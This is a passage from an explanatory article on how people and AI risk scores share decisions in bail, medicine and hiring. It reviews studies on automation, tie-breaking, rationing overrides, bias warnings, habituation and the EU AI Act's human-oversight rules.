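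The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Hiding the predictions in those uncertain cases made almost no difference, because an uncertain prediction gives little information. Both policies beat full automation, so involving people helped. A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the forecasts.

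The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every statement.

Where the law forbids automation, the best policy in their results was to show people the AI's full prediction every time, which clearly beat showing nothing. A simple three-level traffic light worked about as well.

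Dividing cases by the AI's confidence has a serious weakness when the concern is bias, because the AI can be confident about cases it gets wrong. The hospital score that predicted spending underrated Black patients' needs, and the hospital could not have discovered this from the score itself. If the hospital had automated the confident cases, no doctor would have looked at patients whom the score wrongly placed far below the cutoff. A court could limit the damage by automating only lenient decisions, such as releasing people with very low scores. That would prevent automatic detention, but some groups could still benefit more than others.

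### Deciding separately and breaking ties

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose another arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice, so at least one person has chosen every final answer.

Splitting the work this way was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten existing datasets tested, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake news and rearrest, among other subjects. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged about 4.5.

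The gain comes from cases of disagreement, about a third of the total. Their averages imply roughly the following for every 100 cases:

| Person and AI disagree | Cases | Right after seeing advice | Right after a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI is wrong | 13 | 10 | 6 |

People who have already formed an opinion seldom give it up, which protects them from bad advice but makes them reject a lot of good advice. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, so tie-breaking does worse when the AI is wrong, but it does better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. It would do less well with scores as inaccurate as those from most pretrial tools.

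It also takes more work, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested it by recombining answers that people had given separately, so the comparison doesn't show how a person might behave if she knew that a colleague would settle any disagreement.

The tie-breaker's skill made a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the researchers sorted people into three groups by accuracy without AI. With a tie-breaker from the best group, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 percentage points for first deciders in the weakest group and by 5.6 for those in the strongest. With a tie-breaker from the weakest group, it did slightly worse than AI advice. An organisation with a few excellent reviewers should therefore send them the disagreements.

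Those reviewers are easier to find in medicine than in court because the medical datasets contained a correct answer for every case. The estimates for the mid-Atlantic city's bail judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled 10 percent reliably. A court that chose reviewers by reputation could easily choose the wrong ones.

Agreement between a person and an algorithm is also poor protection against a bias they share. If a judge and a formula both overrate the risk of Black defendants, they will agree to detain people who should go free, and those cases won't reach a tie-breaker who reviews only disagreements.

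### Showing advice only where it helps

Another way to divide cases is to have a person decide all of them but see the advice in only some. The radiology results suggest withholding uncertain predictions, since those were the ones that did harm, but the fact-checking results suggest that withholding them doesn't help. The groups differed in expertise and task, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

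Being selective would have helped little in Dane County, where the best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found would have reduced the rate of mistaken decisions by only one percentage point.

The absence of a recommendation can also influence people, as it apparently did in Virginia. A judge who normally sees a score may draw a conclusion when it is missing, so a county that withholds advice should tell her exactly why.

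### Rationing overrides

If most overrides add error, a court might allow each judge only a few. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out when a caseworker should use an override if she has a fixed number for a fixed period. She should use one only if the gain in the present case is larger than the value of keeping it for later.

In the simplest version, she has two cases left and one override. Suppose overriding the last case has a 50 percent chance of doing no good and a 50 percent chance of doing 10 units of good on average. Keeping the override is then worth 5 units, so she should use it now only if it would do more than 5 units of good. She should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, such as preventing a family's safety crisis, but she has less reason to wait if all gains are similar.

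The argument for limiting overrides assumes that the decision-maker can tell how much an override would help. The bail judges who did worse than a lottery plainly couldn't. They would still make fewer mistakes under a limit, but they would keep the overrides they felt surest about, which may not be their best ones. Strict limits would also harm the decisions of a judge with good private information more than those of a judge without it.

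Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers could depart from the usual rule for assigning housing. Overrides towards a type of housing rose when people had recently left it, freeing up places. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. These patterns fit a model in which caseworkers treat overrides as scarce, but staffing and intake schedules could also produce them. The researchers also had to infer the usual rule from past decisions. No county in the study introduced a limit on overrides, so the study couldn't test whether one would help.

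### Warning people that the AI may be biased

Most of these arrangements aim to improve accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested one aimed directly at bias. In the study, 48 people with no legal training granted or denied parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group, in an order that varied between participants.

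On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by about 27 percentage points without help, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and the chart. Gaps between men and women shrank similarly, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer.

The number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. Someone who makes only eight decisions judges four candidates from each group, so a single mistake creates a gap of 25 points. Suppose participants had no bias at all and were right 60 percent of the time, about their actual accuracy. Chance alone would then produce these average gaps:

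| Condition | Decisions | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 19 points | 17 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14 points | 11 points |

The reported improvement is about the size expected if neither the recommendations nor the charts had any effect. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but this calculation suggests they did.

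Participants also couldn't have learned much from either kind of help. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half of the time and generated the charts from random numbers, to control what participants saw. Overall accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions. A warning about bias may still help people who use a real tool, particularly if it lists the kinds of cases to check. An experiment to test this would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

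### When people change as they use the tool

A short experiment can also mislead if people use an aid differently after months of practice. They may come to rely on it too much, start ignoring it, or learn when to trust it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with this possibility.

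They separate several effects that a single average would hide. In an invented example, a hospital measures how many of 100 decisions its doctors get right:

| Doctors' experience of the aid | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 70 |
| Use it for the first time | 76 |
| Still use it after a year | 72 |
| Lose it after a year | 66 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the aid, is a loss of 4, so the overall benefit after a year is 2. The skilling effect, which compares doctors who have lost the aid with those who never had it, is also a loss of 4, which means the doctors have become worse at deciding alone.

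A trial that randomizes each case, as Dane County's did, can give a wrong estimate of the overall benefit. Suppose doctors have the aid in a random half of their cases for a year, and that this weakens their own judgment half as much as constant use would. They get 74 of 100 cases right with the aid and 68 without it. The measured benefit is 6 more correct cases per 100, but the hospital would gain only 2 by introducing the aid everywhere. The trial overstates the gain because the same doctors handle both groups of cases, so using the aid in some cases has made their decisions worse in the others.

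A trial can also understate an aid's eventual benefit, and probably would if doctors needed months of constant use to learn when to trust the aid but saw it in only half of their cases. In Dane County, researchers tested whether earlier advice affected later decisions and found no effect, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect one.

They recommend randomizing the decision-makers instead. Some would always have the aid, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. This design can separate all of the effects, but it needs many decision-makers and gives a less precise estimate of the overall benefit. A county with only one or two bail judges couldn't use it. A larger court could at least give the score to some judges and not to others, and follow both groups for longer than the two months the effect lasted in Travis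 County.

Knowing the separate effects would also help a court decide when to train its judges. If judges do badly with a score at first and improve later, they should practise on old cases before using it on real ones. If they do well at first and then stop paying attention, further training might help.

### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law to a case. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Employers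 can find the date that binds them in the current text of the Act.

A right to reverse the output protects applicants only if overseers notice when they should use it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair.

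The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when the AI was fair, although their own biases still had some influence. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The decisions were simulated, but the participants worked in the relevant professions, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from people recruited online.

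Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, had predicted trouble of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. He thinks the policies may do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

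His objection is persuasive if the purpose of oversight is to catch errors, but people can want a human to decide for other reasons. Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, and a higher court can overturn her decision. This accountability is worth something even if she predicts no better than the formula, provided she had the time and authority to disagree with it.

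An appeal also brings in information that routine review does not. An official who rereads the record that produced a score will struggle to see what the score left out. The defendant in Harris County knew why he had missed court, and the magistrate could release him for that reason only because he had the chance to tell her.
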